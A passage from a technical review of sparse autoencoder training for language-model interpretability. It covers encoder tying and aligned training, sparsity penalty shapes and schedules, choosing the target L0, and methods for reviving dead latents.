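|---|---|---|
| Encoder row for the first feature | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) |
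| Encoder row for the second feature | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) |
| Latent values on (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6, 2.2 | 2, 1 |
| Squared error | 2.66 | 0 |

The tied encoder overestimates both features because each row also responds to the other feature. Each untied row is perpendicular to the other feature's direction, so that feature doesn't affect its output. Encoder biases can't fully correct the tied encoder's error. Biases of −0.6 and −1.2 would give the right values on this token, but on a token that contains only the first feature, with size 2, the first latent would be 1.4 instead of 2.

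Real dictionaries have many more latents than dimensions, so no encoder row can be perpendicular to all the other decoder columns, but it can still tilt away from the features that interfere most. Trained SAEs seem to do this. In the SAE from the replication post, trained on the MLP activations of a one-layer model, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder row and decoder column was 0.5, excluding latents that almost never fired. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports that the average similarity in Gemma Scope's published SAEs for Gemma 2 9B was about 0.8 across most layers and about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama Scope's published SAEs for Llama-3.1 8B, it was well below the Gemma values at every depth. In the toy example, each untied row has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its own column.

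In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trained tied and untied SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. The tied SAEs had fewer dead latents but reconstructed the activations less well.

Results in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) hint that some of the loss comes from the encoder. The paper's SAEs are tied TopK models that save memory by limiting each decoder column to a small random set of coordinates. After training, Mendoza-Smith kept the decoder and replaced the encoder with a slow search that picks latents one at a time and recomputes their values after each pick. On layer 12 of Llama-3.2-1B, with 102 of 2,048 coordinates per column, the search raised the loss recovered from 75.8% to 79.8%. For an untied SAE with about the same number of decoder weights, the search raised it only from 87.3% to 88.0%. The tied encoder was therefore making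 poorer use of its decoder. However, the untied SAE had only 816 latents to the tied SAE's 16,384, and choosing the right latents is easier in a small dictionary, so tying may explain only part of the difference.

### The alignment score

Aligned training is a weaker constraint that leaves the encoder room to avoid interference. Brzozowski and Chung start from a quantity they call the alignment score, which is the dot product of a latent's encoder row e_i and its decoder column v_i:

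```
a_i = e_i · v_i
```

Unlike cosine similarity, the score depends on the lengths of the encoder row and decoder column, but halving one and doubling the other leaves it unchanged. The two vectors can have a score of 1 without being parallel. Both untied rows in the toy example have a score of exactly 1.

The reason to expect a score of 1 comes from an SAE with a single latent, no biases and no sparsity penalty, trained on one activation x. Perfect reconstruction requires

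```
x = ReLU(e · x) v
```

The right-hand side is a multiple of v, so x = αv for some positive number α. Substituting gives αv = α(e · v)v, so e · v = 1. If the activation grows by one unit along the latent's direction, the latent's value must also grow by one unit.

In published SAEs for Pythia 70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, Brzozowski and Chung found that the alignment scores form two groups, with many latents close to 1 and a substantial share close to 0. They conjecture that latents with scores near or below 0 are artifacts of training. In one SAE on Pythia's MLP activations, the score had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely a latent matched its nearest counterpart in a larger SAE. Its correlation with an automated interpretability score was only 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation, so a high alignment score is weak evidence that a person could interpret a particular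 latent.

According to a comment on the replication post, an earlier plot in *Towards Monosemanticity* showed the same dot product close to 1 for latents that fired often and spread widely around 0 for those that almost never fired. The commenter suggested that the rare latents were dying. When a latent's row and column are unrelated, firing mostly adds error, so training pushes it to fire less.

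### How aligned training works

Aligned training forces every score to equal 1. It replaces the encoder matrix with a free matrix A and computes each encoder row from A and the decoder:

```
e_i = A_i + [(1 − A_i · v_i) / ‖v_i‖²] v_i
```

The formula adds just enough of v_i to the encoder row to make their dot product equal to 1. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and the encoder row is A = (0, 1), their dot product is 0.8. Since v has length one, the formula adds 0.2v = (0.12, 0.16). The row becomes (0.12, 1.16), and its dot product with v is 0.072 + 0.928 = 1.

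The optimizer trains A, the decoder and both biases by ordinary gradient descent, using the penalty weighted by column length. Training can still move the encoder row in any direction perpendicular to v, so the row can turn away from other features, which tied weights would prevent. The method adds no setting to tune, and it needs one fewer trainable weight per latent because the constraint determines one coordinate of each row from the others.

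The derivation does not hold exactly for a full SAE. For example, if the encoder bias is negative, a score of 1 makes every active value too small by the size of the bias, unless interference from other latents makes up the difference. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the constraint helps.

### What aligned training changes

Brzozowski and Chung trained ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on 50 million tokens, at layer 8 of Pythia 160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They used dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and four values of λ for the ReLU SAEs.

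Aligned ReLU SAEs reconstructed better than standard ones at matched L0 on both models, at all three dictionary sizes and with all four penalties. On Gemma, alignment improved reconstruction for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs over only part of the sparsity range. In a longer Gemma run with 500 million tokens and 65,000 latents, the aligned SAE also reconstructed better than the published SAEBench checkpoints, so the gain is not due only to a weak baseline.

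**Dead latents.** About 20% of latents were dead in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,000 latents, and almost none were dead in the aligned ones. The result also held for TopK and BatchTopK and in the longer run. The 20% baseline is high, though, since Anthropic reported fewer than 1% dead latents with the same penalty in longer training runs on other models. The constraint prevents latents from dying, but it should not revive latents that a large offset in the activations silences from the start, because a silent latent still gets no gradient from the main loss. Neither test model is among the protein or vision models where Simon and colleagues found the worst offsets.

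Aligned training can also be combined with p-annealing, a schedule that gradually changes the shape of the sparsity penalty. On Pythia, p-annealing alone left about 27% of latents dead, while the combination left almost none dead. The combination also explained more variance than p-annealing alone at most sparsity levels, but p-annealing alone recovered slightly more of the language model's loss at the sparsest settings.

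Brzozowski and Chung measure how far two SAEs trained from different random seeds agree by matching each decoder column in one SAE with its most similar column in the other and averaging the cosine similarities. For TopK SAEs on Gemma with 65,000 latents and k = 20, pairs of aligned SAEs agreed more than pairs of standard SAEs throughout training, and the gap widened. They argue that tying each encoder row's position to its decoder column leaves fewer equally good solutions for different seeds to reach. Fewer dead latents may also contribute, because a dead latent keeps much of its random starting direction.

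**Removing spurious correlations.** This SAEBench test trains a classifier on data where two attributes go together, such as profession and gender. It then zeroes the latents that represent the unwanted attribute and measures how well the classifier does on balanced data. A high score means the SAE has put the two attributes in separate latents. With 65,000 latents on Pythia, aligned SAEs scored higher at every sparsity level. On Gemma, standard SAEs scored slightly higher up to an L0 of about 110. Above that, aligned SAEs scored higher, and their lead grew with L0.

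Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the SAE has to be more selective about which latents it uses. But an SAE with a higher L0 is less selective, so the Gemma result is evidence against their suggestion. The result also weakens the case for aligned training at low L0, where *SAEBench* found the largest differences between methods.

The evidence for the method so far comes from only two small language models, and Brzozowski and Chung list larger models and different training regimes as open questions.

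### Penalizing large weights

An L2 weight penalty is a softer way to restrict the weights. It adds the sum of their squares, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the loss. If the decoder columns have a fixed length, their contribution to the penalty is constant, so the penalty acts only on the encoder.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tested these combinations on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with three seeds each. The table gives two measures of agreement between seeds. The looser one counts a latent as matched if its decoder column has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that of a counterpart. The stricter one requires both the encoder and the decoder to match the same counterpart, and excludes latents whose own encoder row and decoder column are barely aligned.

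| Start and decoder | Weight penalty | Decoder column has a match | Encoder and decoder both match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent start, free columns | None | 3.6% | 0% |
| Transpose start, columns of length one | None | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Independent start, free columns | L2 | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| Transpose start, columns of length one | L2 | 42.9% | 22.5% |

Transpose initialization and fixed column lengths together made the decoders much more similar, but the encoders agreed only when the weight penalty was added. For TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, adding the penalty to them raised the stricter measure from under 2% to about 35%.

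The gain came with a large loss of latents. At k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents survived by the paper's test, which requires a cosine similarity above 0.1 between a latent's encoder row and decoder column. Steering means adding a latent's decoder column to the activations to change what the language model writes. It succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the surviving latents, compared with 6.3% without the weight penalty. But these rates cover only latents for which an automated method found a valid explanation, which were 185 of 300 sampled latents with the penalty and all 300 without it.

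Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a suitable dictionary size and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar latents, but they did not train such an SAE to check.

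## The sparsity penalty, its strength and its schedule

In an SAE with an L1 penalty, the coefficient λ sets how much a latent must improve the reconstruction for its activation to lower the loss. Newly initialized latents improve it very little, so a λ that suits a trained SAE can stop many of them from activating. Many recipes therefore start λ at zero and raise it during training.

### Why a full-strength penalty kills latents early

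Suppose the activations have a typical length of √d, each encoder row equals its decoder column, and all biases are zero. A latent pointing in a random direction then has pre-activations with a typical size of 1. By the shrinkage formula from the first section, its best value on a token is the pre-activation minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. At λ = 5, which Anthropic has used at this scale, the best value is above zero only when the pre-activation exceeds 2.5. If the pre-activations are roughly normally distributed, this happens on about 0.6% of tokens, although the latent starts out firing on half of them. Training therefore pushes the latent's value down on nearly every token where it fires. A latent that already pointed along a real feature might have a pre-activation of 10 and lose only a quarter of it.

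Competition between latents also pushes their activations down. In an SAE with 131,072 latents, a 0.6% firing rate means about 800 latents fire on each token. Their decoder columns overlap, so the others already remove much of the error that any one latent could remove, and the penalty pushes each activation down further. A latent that fires on no tokens gets no gradient, so it stays inactive.

In February 2024, Anthropic proposed the same process to explain a pattern in its 2023 design. In very wide SAEs, most latents fired extremely rarely, and these latents had nearly parallel encoder rows but random-looking decoder columns. Anthropic hypothesized that they never learned a useful decoder direction, so the gradient pushed their values down whenever they fired.

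The parallel rows are a side effect of subtracting the decoder bias. Some neurons in the language model are only weakly active across the whole dataset, so after the subtraction each has a nearly constant nonzero value. A weight of the opposite sign on such a neuron lowers the latent's pre-activation on every token, as a negative encoder bias would. Gradients that lower a latent's pre-activation therefore build up the same weights in every failing latent. Anthropic concluded that the L1 penalty had killed the latents in the cluster before they found a useful direction.

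At λ = 0, all of the gradient comes from the reconstruction error, which turns each latent towards directions that reduce it. A latent that already points in such a direction can stay active as λ rises, because it reduces the reconstruction error by more than the penalty adds to the loss. A ramp can't help latents that a large offset in the activations keeps inactive from the start, because they get no gradient at any λ.

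### How long to ramp

Published ramps for λ last from under 1% of training to all of it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) used one of the shortest, for SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe raises λ until the last step, as does the recipe in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens et al., 2025), which was used on a vision model. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) follows most of Anthropic's 2025 recipe but shortens the ramp so that the penalty doesn't keep changing for most of the run.

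| Recipe | SAE and penalty | λ rises from zero over | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | JumpReLU, L0 | 10,000 steps (41 million tokens) | 0.3–1% |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | ReLU, L1 | the first 5% of steps | 5% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU, tanh | 100 million tokens | 10% |
| *SynthSAEBench* | ReLU, L1 | 67 million synthetic samples | 33% |
| Beattie and colleagues | ReLU, L1 | 100 million image patches | 100% |
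| Anthropic, January 2025 | JumpReLU, tanh | every step | 100% |

If λ ramps up over the whole run, it reaches its final value only at the last step. Anthropic's 2025 recipe also lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training, so the last fifth of the increase in λ happens while the weight updates are shrinking, and the SAE may not fully adapt to the final penalty. If the ramp is very short, λ may reach full strength before the latents have found useful directions.

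Neither Anthropic nor Lieberum and colleagues compare ramp lengths, and their recipes differ in too many other ways to isolate the ramp's effect. The closest evidence is in *SynthSAEBench*. Its L1 SAEs had no trouble with dead latents as long as λ rose gradually, though the paper gives no figures for runs without a ramp. Its JumpReLU SAEs started at λ = 1 with no ramp and still had few dead latents. That result depended on a starting threshold, window width and column length tuned for the synthetic data, but there is reason to expect it from how JumpReLU SAEs learn to be sparse.

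### What the shape of the penalty changes

The slope of the penalty at a latent's current value determines how hard training pushes that value down. L1 has the same slope everywhere. The table compares L1 with tanh(4x), which rises steeply near zero and then levels off at 1, and with √x, which lies in between. Here x is a latent's value, multiplied by the length of its decoder column if the columns can change length.

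| x | L1 penalty | L1 slope | tanh(4x) penalty | tanh(4x) slope | √x penalty | √x slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.380 | 3.42 | 0.316 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.000 | below 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.24 | 0.22 |

The L1 penalty is five times as large for a latent with a value of 5 as for one with a value of 1, and it shrinks both by the same amount. The tanh(4x) penalty is almost exactly 1 for both and barely shrinks either, so the total is close to the number of active latents.

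For a single latent with true size a and activation f, the penalty in (a − f)² + λ tanh(4f) adds roughly a fixed λ to the loss when the latent fires. At λ = 10, a latent of true size 5 should fire, because the loss at zero activation is 25. One of true size 3 should stay at zero, where the loss is only 9. But gradient descent doesn't always find the better option. At λ = 10 and a = 5, it pushes any f below about 0.34 to zero, because the penalty rises faster there than the reconstruction error falls. A steep penalty near zero can therefore stop latents from growing while their responses are still weak, which makes it more important to ramp up λ gradually.

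Anthropic tested a tanh penalty in ReLU SAEs in early 2024, hoping to remove shrinkage. The penalty, (A/B) tanh(Bx), has slope A near zero, like an L1 penalty with λ = A. The tanh SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret.

Anthropic traced the problem to latents that fired too often. The tanh SAEs had many more high-frequency latents than the L1 SAEs, and the most frequent ones fired on more than 10% of tokens. Neither varying A and B over a wide range nor making small changes to the architecture fixed this. One theory was that L1 keeps latents rare by also penalizing their strong activations. If this worked only through the total downward push on a latent, which is the simplest version of the theory, a strong enough tanh penalty should also remove the frequent latents, but it did not. Anthropic set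 the approach aside and suggested that fine-tuning after training looked like a more promising way to fix shrinkage.

Informal experiments on GPT-2 small gave a similar but milder result. The penalty was x/(x + ε), which also levels off, plus a term that discouraged very rare latents. Three of five SAEs had both lower L0 and lower error than an L1 reference. One of the three had seven latents that fired on more than 20% of tokens, while the reference had none. On a quick inspection, these seven looked reasonably interpretable, and several tracked a token's position in the text, so a high firing rate doesn't always mean a latent is meaningless.

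### Training a threshold that has no gradient

On a single token, a tiny change in a JumpReLU latent's threshold θ_i almost never moves it past the pre-activation z_i, so an L0 penalty gives the threshold no gradient there. The average loss over all tokens does change smoothly. If θ_i rises by a small amount δ, the latent falls silent on the tokens whose pre-activation lay between the old threshold and the new one. This is a fraction p_i(θ_i) × δ of all tokens, where p_i is the probability density of the latent's pre-activations. Each of those tokens saves λ but has a different reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in *Jumping Ahead*, derive

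```
∂E[L]/∂θ_i  =  ( E[ I_i | z_i = θ_i ] − λ ) × p_i(θ_i)

I_i  =  2 θ_i v_i · (x − x̂)
```

where I_i measures how much the squared error rises when the latent falls silent. If silencing the latent costs more than λ on tokens at the threshold, the gradient is positive and training lowers the threshold. If it costs less, the threshold rises.

Almost no token lies exactly at the threshold, so the derivative has to come from tokens close to it. The straight-through estimator uses those within a window of width ε, called the bandwidth, centred on θ_i. In a batch of N tokens, the estimate is

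```
(1 / Nε)  ×  sum of (I_i − λ) over tokens with |z_i − θ_i| < ε/2
```

Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the estimator's artificial derivative gives exactly this estimate of the true gradient. They use a window that weights all its tokens equally and report similar results with other common window shapes.

A wider bandwidth makes the estimate of the threshold's gradient less noisy but more biased. In Gemma Scope, activations have a mean squared length of 1, the bandwidth is 0.001 and a batch has 4,096 tokens. For a random latent on Gemma 2 2B, where d = 2,304, pre-activations have a typical size of about 0.02, so about 80 tokens per batch fall inside a window near zero. Once the threshold rises to where pre-activations are rare, the window might contain only one or two tokens, making the estimate very noisy. A wider window contains more tokens, but many of them are too far from the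 threshold to be useful for estimating the effect of moving it.

Lieberum and colleagues saw both effects in sweeps over several layers and sites. When the window was too wide, the SAEs were sparse but reconstructed less well than they could have. When it was too narrow, the thresholds failed to train and the SAEs were not sparse. A width of 0.001 was a good compromise, though *Jumping Ahead* suggests that statistical methods might be a more principled way to choose it.

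In this method the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights get gradients only from the reconstruction error, much as in a TopK SAE. The penalty can therefore silence a latent by raising its threshold, but it can't shrink the latent's encoder row or turn that row away from a direction the latent is still learning. This may be why the JumpReLU SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* worked without a penalty ramp.

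### The return to tanh

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe combines a JumpReLU activation with the penalty λ Σ tanh(4 f_i ‖v_i‖), using a bandwidth of 2 on activations scaled to an average length of √d. This is roughly 40 times Gemma Scope's bandwidth of 0.001, which would be about 0.05 on the same scale for d = 2,304. The gradient from the straight-through estimator reaches all the SAE's parameters. Final values of λ are around 10 to 20, and a small extra loss on silent latents helps keep them alive.

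The January 2025 note doesn't explain why Anthropic returned to the tanh penalty it had set aside a year earlier, and it doesn't give firing frequencies. JumpReLU's threshold may be the reason. A latent often responds weakly to tokens that don't contain its feature. A ReLU latent can remove these false responses only by lowering its encoder bias, which also reduces its value on tokens that do contain the feature. An L1 penalty favors that reduction, but a tanh penalty is flat at large values, so the reconstruction error keeps the bias from falling and the weak responses remain. A JumpReLU latent can block them with its threshold and leave strong values unchanged.

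The threshold probably doesn't eliminate all frequent latents, since the JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* had more of them than Gated SAEs, which use an L1 penalty. This fits Anthropic's theory that penalizing strong activations helps keep latents rare. However, the frequent latents became easier to interpret as the SAEs became sparser, and a sparse JumpReLU SAE may have few enough of them to tolerate.

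### Changing the shape during training

p-annealing, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2024, moves gradually from L1 towards an L0 penalty. The penalty is

```
λ Σ f_i^p
```

and p starts at 1 and falls during training. At p = 1 this is the ordinary L1 penalty. As p approaches zero, f^p approaches 1 for every active latent, so the sum approaches the number of active latents. The √x columns in the table above show p = 0.5, where a latent with a value of 5 feels less than a quarter of the L1 slope. Shrinkage therefore falls as training proceeds. Lowering p also changes the total size of the penalty, so the schedule has to adjust λ to keep the balance with the reconstruction error.

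Starting at p = 1 gives latents time to learn their directions while the penalty's push on weak activations is still moderate. That push later becomes severe: at p = 0.5, the penalty's slope is 5 at an activation of 0.01 and 50 at 0.0001, and it grows without limit as the activation approaches zero. This plausibly explains why Brzozowski and Chung found 27% of latents dead when they used p-annealing on its own on Pythia.

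### Steering λ towards a target L0

Because the λ that gives a particular L0 varies from site to site, *SynthSAEBench* adjusts λ during the run. Its controller multiplies λ by a factor m and updates m after every batch:

```
m ← m × (1 ± 0.0003 × g × tanh(10 × |L0 − target| / target))
```

The sign is plus when L0 is above the target and minus when it is below. L0 here is a running average over roughly the last 100 batches, because single-batch values are noisy. The factor m has to stay between 0.01 and 100.

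If the target is 25 and L0 is 50, m grows by 0.03% per step and doubles in about 2,300 of the run's roughly 195,000 steps. At an L0 of 26, it grows by about 0.011% per step. The number g is normally 1, but it drops to 0.01 whenever L0 is already moving towards the target. Without this reduction, the controller would keep raising λ while the SAE was still responding to earlier increases, and L0 would overshoot.

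The controller starts immediately for JumpReLU SAEs, but only after the initial ramp for L1 SAEs. During the ramp, L0 is far above the target, so the controller would raise λ quickly and undo the gradual start.

Reaching a target L0 that differs from the number of active features in the data may require a large change in λ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs with Anthropic's 2025 method on synthetic activations with 11 active features on average, and L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ. Lowering L0 to 5 would take a much larger λ than the gap between 11 and 5 suggests.

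### Schedules for k

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no λ, but k can change during training. Starting with a large k and lowering it corresponds to raising λ from zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested both lowering and raising k on the same synthetic data, with BatchTopK SAEs that all finished at the correct L0 of 11. k changed linearly from its starting value to 11 over the first 25,000 steps and stayed there for the last 5,000.

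The SAE that started at k = 20 learned the correct features, while the one that started at k = 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. The researchers suggest that when k is too small, the SAE settles into a local minimum, a solution that small changes can only make worse, and that raising k later doesn't get it out. This supports starting with dense activations, as a λ ramp does.

The experiment has only 50 features, and a dense start can hurt in other settings. Wang and colleagues found that their subspace initialization lost its benefit when k started high and stayed there for long. A falling k and a constant k of 11 both learned the correct features, but *Sparse but Wrong* doesn't compare the two. A schedule for k therefore has no demonstrated advantage over a well-chosen constant.

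### Which L0 to aim for

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that every SAE has a correct L0, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns latents that don't match the model's features. Reading plots of error against L0 as a tradeoff assumes instead that sparsity is a matter of preference, where a lower L0 gives simpler explanations and a higher one gives better reconstructions.

When the sparsity penalty allows too few active latents, an SAE can learn latents that mix features which often occur together. Suppose two features have size 1 and directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second occurs on 60% of the tokens where the first occurs. If the SAE can use only one latent on these tokens, a decoder column of (1, 0) has an average squared error of 0.6. A column of (1, 0.6) has an error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, so training favors the mixed latent. If the SAE could use two latents, separate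 latents would reconstruct both features exactly and the mixture would have no advantage.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first tested this with five features, of which two were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for four of the features each took on part of the fifth feature, which was correlated with those four. When the correlations were negative, the latents took on a negative part of the fifth feature. They note that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter, because the two rarely appear together.

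With 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. At L0s of 1 and 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the SAE built from the true features, although their latents did not closely resemble those features. Below the true L0, the wrong dictionary would therefore look better on a plot of error against L0. Training at an L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents, but many were still correct, while at an L0 of 5 every latent was affected.

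The true features of real activations are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that doesn't need them. They subtract the decoder bias from a batch of activations, project each activation onto every decoder column, and sort all the projections from largest to smallest. They then take the value at position n times the batch size, where n is well above any plausible L0. If each latent represents a single feature, most columns have projections near zero for a random activation, so this value is small. Latents that mix features overlap with many activations and raise it. On the synthetic data, the value was lowest at an L0 of 11. The average absolute cosine similarity between decoder columns gave a similar result.

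On language models, the researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and compared the measure with sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a concept. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2 1B, the measure rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and probing performance peaked near the same L0. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the measure was lowest at an L0 of 200–250. Most of the published SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. *SAEBench* recommends testing L0 values from 20 to 200, which reaches only the lower end of their optimum for Gemma.

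The evidence that a low L0 damages latents is stronger than the evidence for any particular optimal L0. On the synthetic data, the damage follows from the loss itself. On language models, the measure rose steeply at low L0 in every case but varied at high L0. At layer 5 of Gemma it was almost flat over a long range, and for JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12 it had a clear minimum only for n near half the dictionary size. Different latents may also need different sparsity. In the BatchTopK SAEs, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK at probing when L0 was high.

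The correct L0 should also depend on the dictionary size, because an SAE with latents for only some of the features needs only enough active latents to represent those features. *SynthSAEBench*, a later paper by the same two researchers, is consistent with this. Its synthetic data have 16,384 features and a true L0 of 34, but its SAEs have only 4,096 latents, and an L0 of 25 seemed to work well for most of them. An optimum of 200–250 for 32,768 latents on one layer therefore may not apply to other sizes or models.

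No L0 made those SAEs accurate either. *SynthSAEBench* treats each latent as a detector for the true feature it most resembles. Raising L0 made latents fire on more of the tokens that contained their feature, but also on more tokens that didn't. The best architecture reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 at its best L0. Someone who needs few false alarms might choose a lower L0 than someone who needs to catch every occurrence.

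Finding the minimum currently requires training SAEs at many values of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find it within a single run. Every 100 steps, their method changes L0 slightly, checks whether the measure rose or fell, and adjusts L0 to lower the measure. It starts with a high L0 because dropping below the correct value can do lasting damage, and it leans slightly towards lower values because the measure is nearly flat above the correct one. This worked very well on synthetic data. On language models it needed a lot of tuning, since the measure responds to a change in L0 only after many steps and the search can easily overshoot.

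## Dead latents during training and the methods that revive them

Gradually raising the sparsity coefficient λ gives latents time to learn useful directions, but some still stop activating later in training. These dead latents get no gradient from the ordinary loss, so most recipes add a separate mechanism to revive them.

### How a live latent fades

On a token where latent i fires, the loss of an L1 SAE changes with the latent's value at the rate

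```
∂L/∂f_i  =  λ − 2 v_i · (x − x̂)
```

where v_i is the latent's decoder column. The second term is large when the remaining error points along v_i. If the column has no useful direction, the second term averages about zero or less, and the penalty wins. Each firing then lowers the latent's bias and shrinks its response, so it fires on fewer tokens afterwards.

This decline slows because the weights change only when the latent fires. In batches of 4,096 tokens, a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 gets a gradient in about a third of the batches. A latent that fires on one token in a million gets a gradient about once every 244 batches. A run can therefore end with many latents that are almost dead.

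Anthropic's 2023 SAEs contained a group of latents that rarely fired, which became known as the ultralow-density cluster. The most detailed measurements come from Neel Nanda's replication, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on two billion activations from the 2,048 MLP neurons of a one-layer model. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and they formed a separate peak in the histogram of firing rates. Of these, 97.5% had an encoder row with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the cluster's average row. On one token, 95% of the cluster fired. Removing the cluster lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

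Anthropic's explanation (see the previous section) is that failing latents have their weight on neurons that are weakly active on all text, where it acts as an extra negative bias. Anthropic also found that almost every healthy latent has similar weight on these neurons, but healthy latents also have large weights elsewhere, which failing latents have lost.

This account fits two of Nanda's other results. A run with a different random seed produced a cluster in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.96), which is expected if the direction depends on which of the language model's neurons are weakly active. When Nanda trained an SAE with its weights kept orthogonal to the shared direction, a new cluster formed around a different direction. This is also expected if several weakly active neurons can serve as a negative bias, because blocking one combination of them leaves others available.

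Late in Nanda's training run, at around 1.6 billion tokens, the cluster of rare latents began to fire more often. By 2 billion tokens, most of them fired on between one token in 30,000 and one in 10,000. A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that these latents were dying, quoting Anthropic's remark that longer training kills more latents, but dying latents should only become rarer. The bug that left the decoder columns' lengths free in this run may be part of the reason for the rise, since longer columns weaken an L1 penalty.

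### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues' remedy in *Towards Monosemanticity* was to give dead latents new weights a few times during the run. They did this at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, as follows:

1. Find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random sample of 819,200 activations.
3. For each dead latent, draw one activation from the sample, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
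4. Rescale that activation to length one and use it as the new decoder column.
5. Use the same direction for the encoder row, with a length of 0.2 times the average encoder row of the live latents, and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimizer's stored values for every weight that changed.

If activations are drawn with probability proportional to their squared loss, new latents tend to point at the inputs the SAE reconstructs worst. Squaring the loss also makes the method sensitive to outliers. Suppose one token in 1,000 has ten times the usual norm and the SAE's relative error is the same on every token. An outlier's loss is then 100 times as large and its weight in the draw 10,000 times as large, so about 91% of the new latents would start out pointing at outliers. Normalizing each token or leaving out the extreme ones prevents this.

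A short encoder row keeps a resampled latent's first contributions small. With a zero bias and a row of normal length, the latent could fire strongly on many tokens and disrupt reconstructions that the live latents had already learned. Some recipes also lower the learning rate after resampling and then raise it again.

The optimizer reset matters because Adam's running averages were computed from the old weights' gradients. At the usual decay rate of 0.999, the average of squared gradients is still 37% of its former value after 1,000 steps without firing, which would make the new latent's first updates too small. After 12,500 such steps, the averages have almost vanished even without a reset.

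Nanda's later recipe checked firing rates every 120 million tokens and reset every latent that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000 by drawing new random weights. Nanda suspects that this shortcut may be why the cluster was so large. In the main SAE from *Towards Monosemanticity*, 4% of latents were dead and 7% were in the cluster. Firing rates also rose late in Nanda's run, which lifted many of the cluster's latents above the cutoff, so the resets no longer applied to them.

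Mendoza-Smith (2026) uses a variant of resampling for SAEs that restrict each decoder column to a small random set of coordinates. In runs of 5,000 steps with 256 activations per batch, the code checks every 1,000 steps for latents that fired fewer than five times in the last 256,000 activations. It replaces each of these latents' decoder columns with the largest reconstruction error in the current batch, restricted to that column's coordinates. It then sets the latent's encoder row to the transpose of the new column and its encoder bias to zero. It skips resampling if more than 80% of latents are dead.

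Using the error instead of the activation makes sense because most of an activation may already be well reconstructed. Suppose a centred activation is (3, 0.5) and a live latent already supplies the 3. A column along the activation would be (0.99, 0.16), which nearly duplicates the live latent, while a column along the error would be (0, 1), the direction of the missing part.

Mendoza-Smith's rule would not work unchanged in an ordinary SAE. It assigns the same worst error to every dead latent found in a check, so those latents would all become identical. Mendoza-Smith's method avoids this by restricting each column to a random set of coordinates, so each column keeps a different part of the error.

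The cutoff of five firings is also strict. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 has roughly an 88% chance of falling below it at any check, even if it tracks a real feature. Bricken and colleagues' rule exempts any latent that has fired at all, with the drawback that it also leaves nearly dead ones alone.

### Ghost gradients

By January 2024, Anthropic had found that the share of dead latents grew with dictionary size and that very large SAEs could easily have more than 50% dead even with resampling. Its proposed replacement, ghost gradients, adds a term to the loss at every step instead of resetting weights occasionally:

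1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the reconstruction error e.
2. Run it again with only the dead latents, meaning those that have not fired for 2 million tokens, and replace ReLU with the exponential function.
3. Scale the dead latents' combined output to half the length of e.
4. Compute the squared difference between e and this scaled output.
5. Multiply the result by whatever factor makes it equal to the normal reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

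The exponential lets a gradient reach dead latents. At a pre-activation of −3, ReLU's output and slope are both zero, while the exponential's are both about 0.05. The exponential is positive and increasing at every pre-activation, so training can always raise or lower a dead latent's response.

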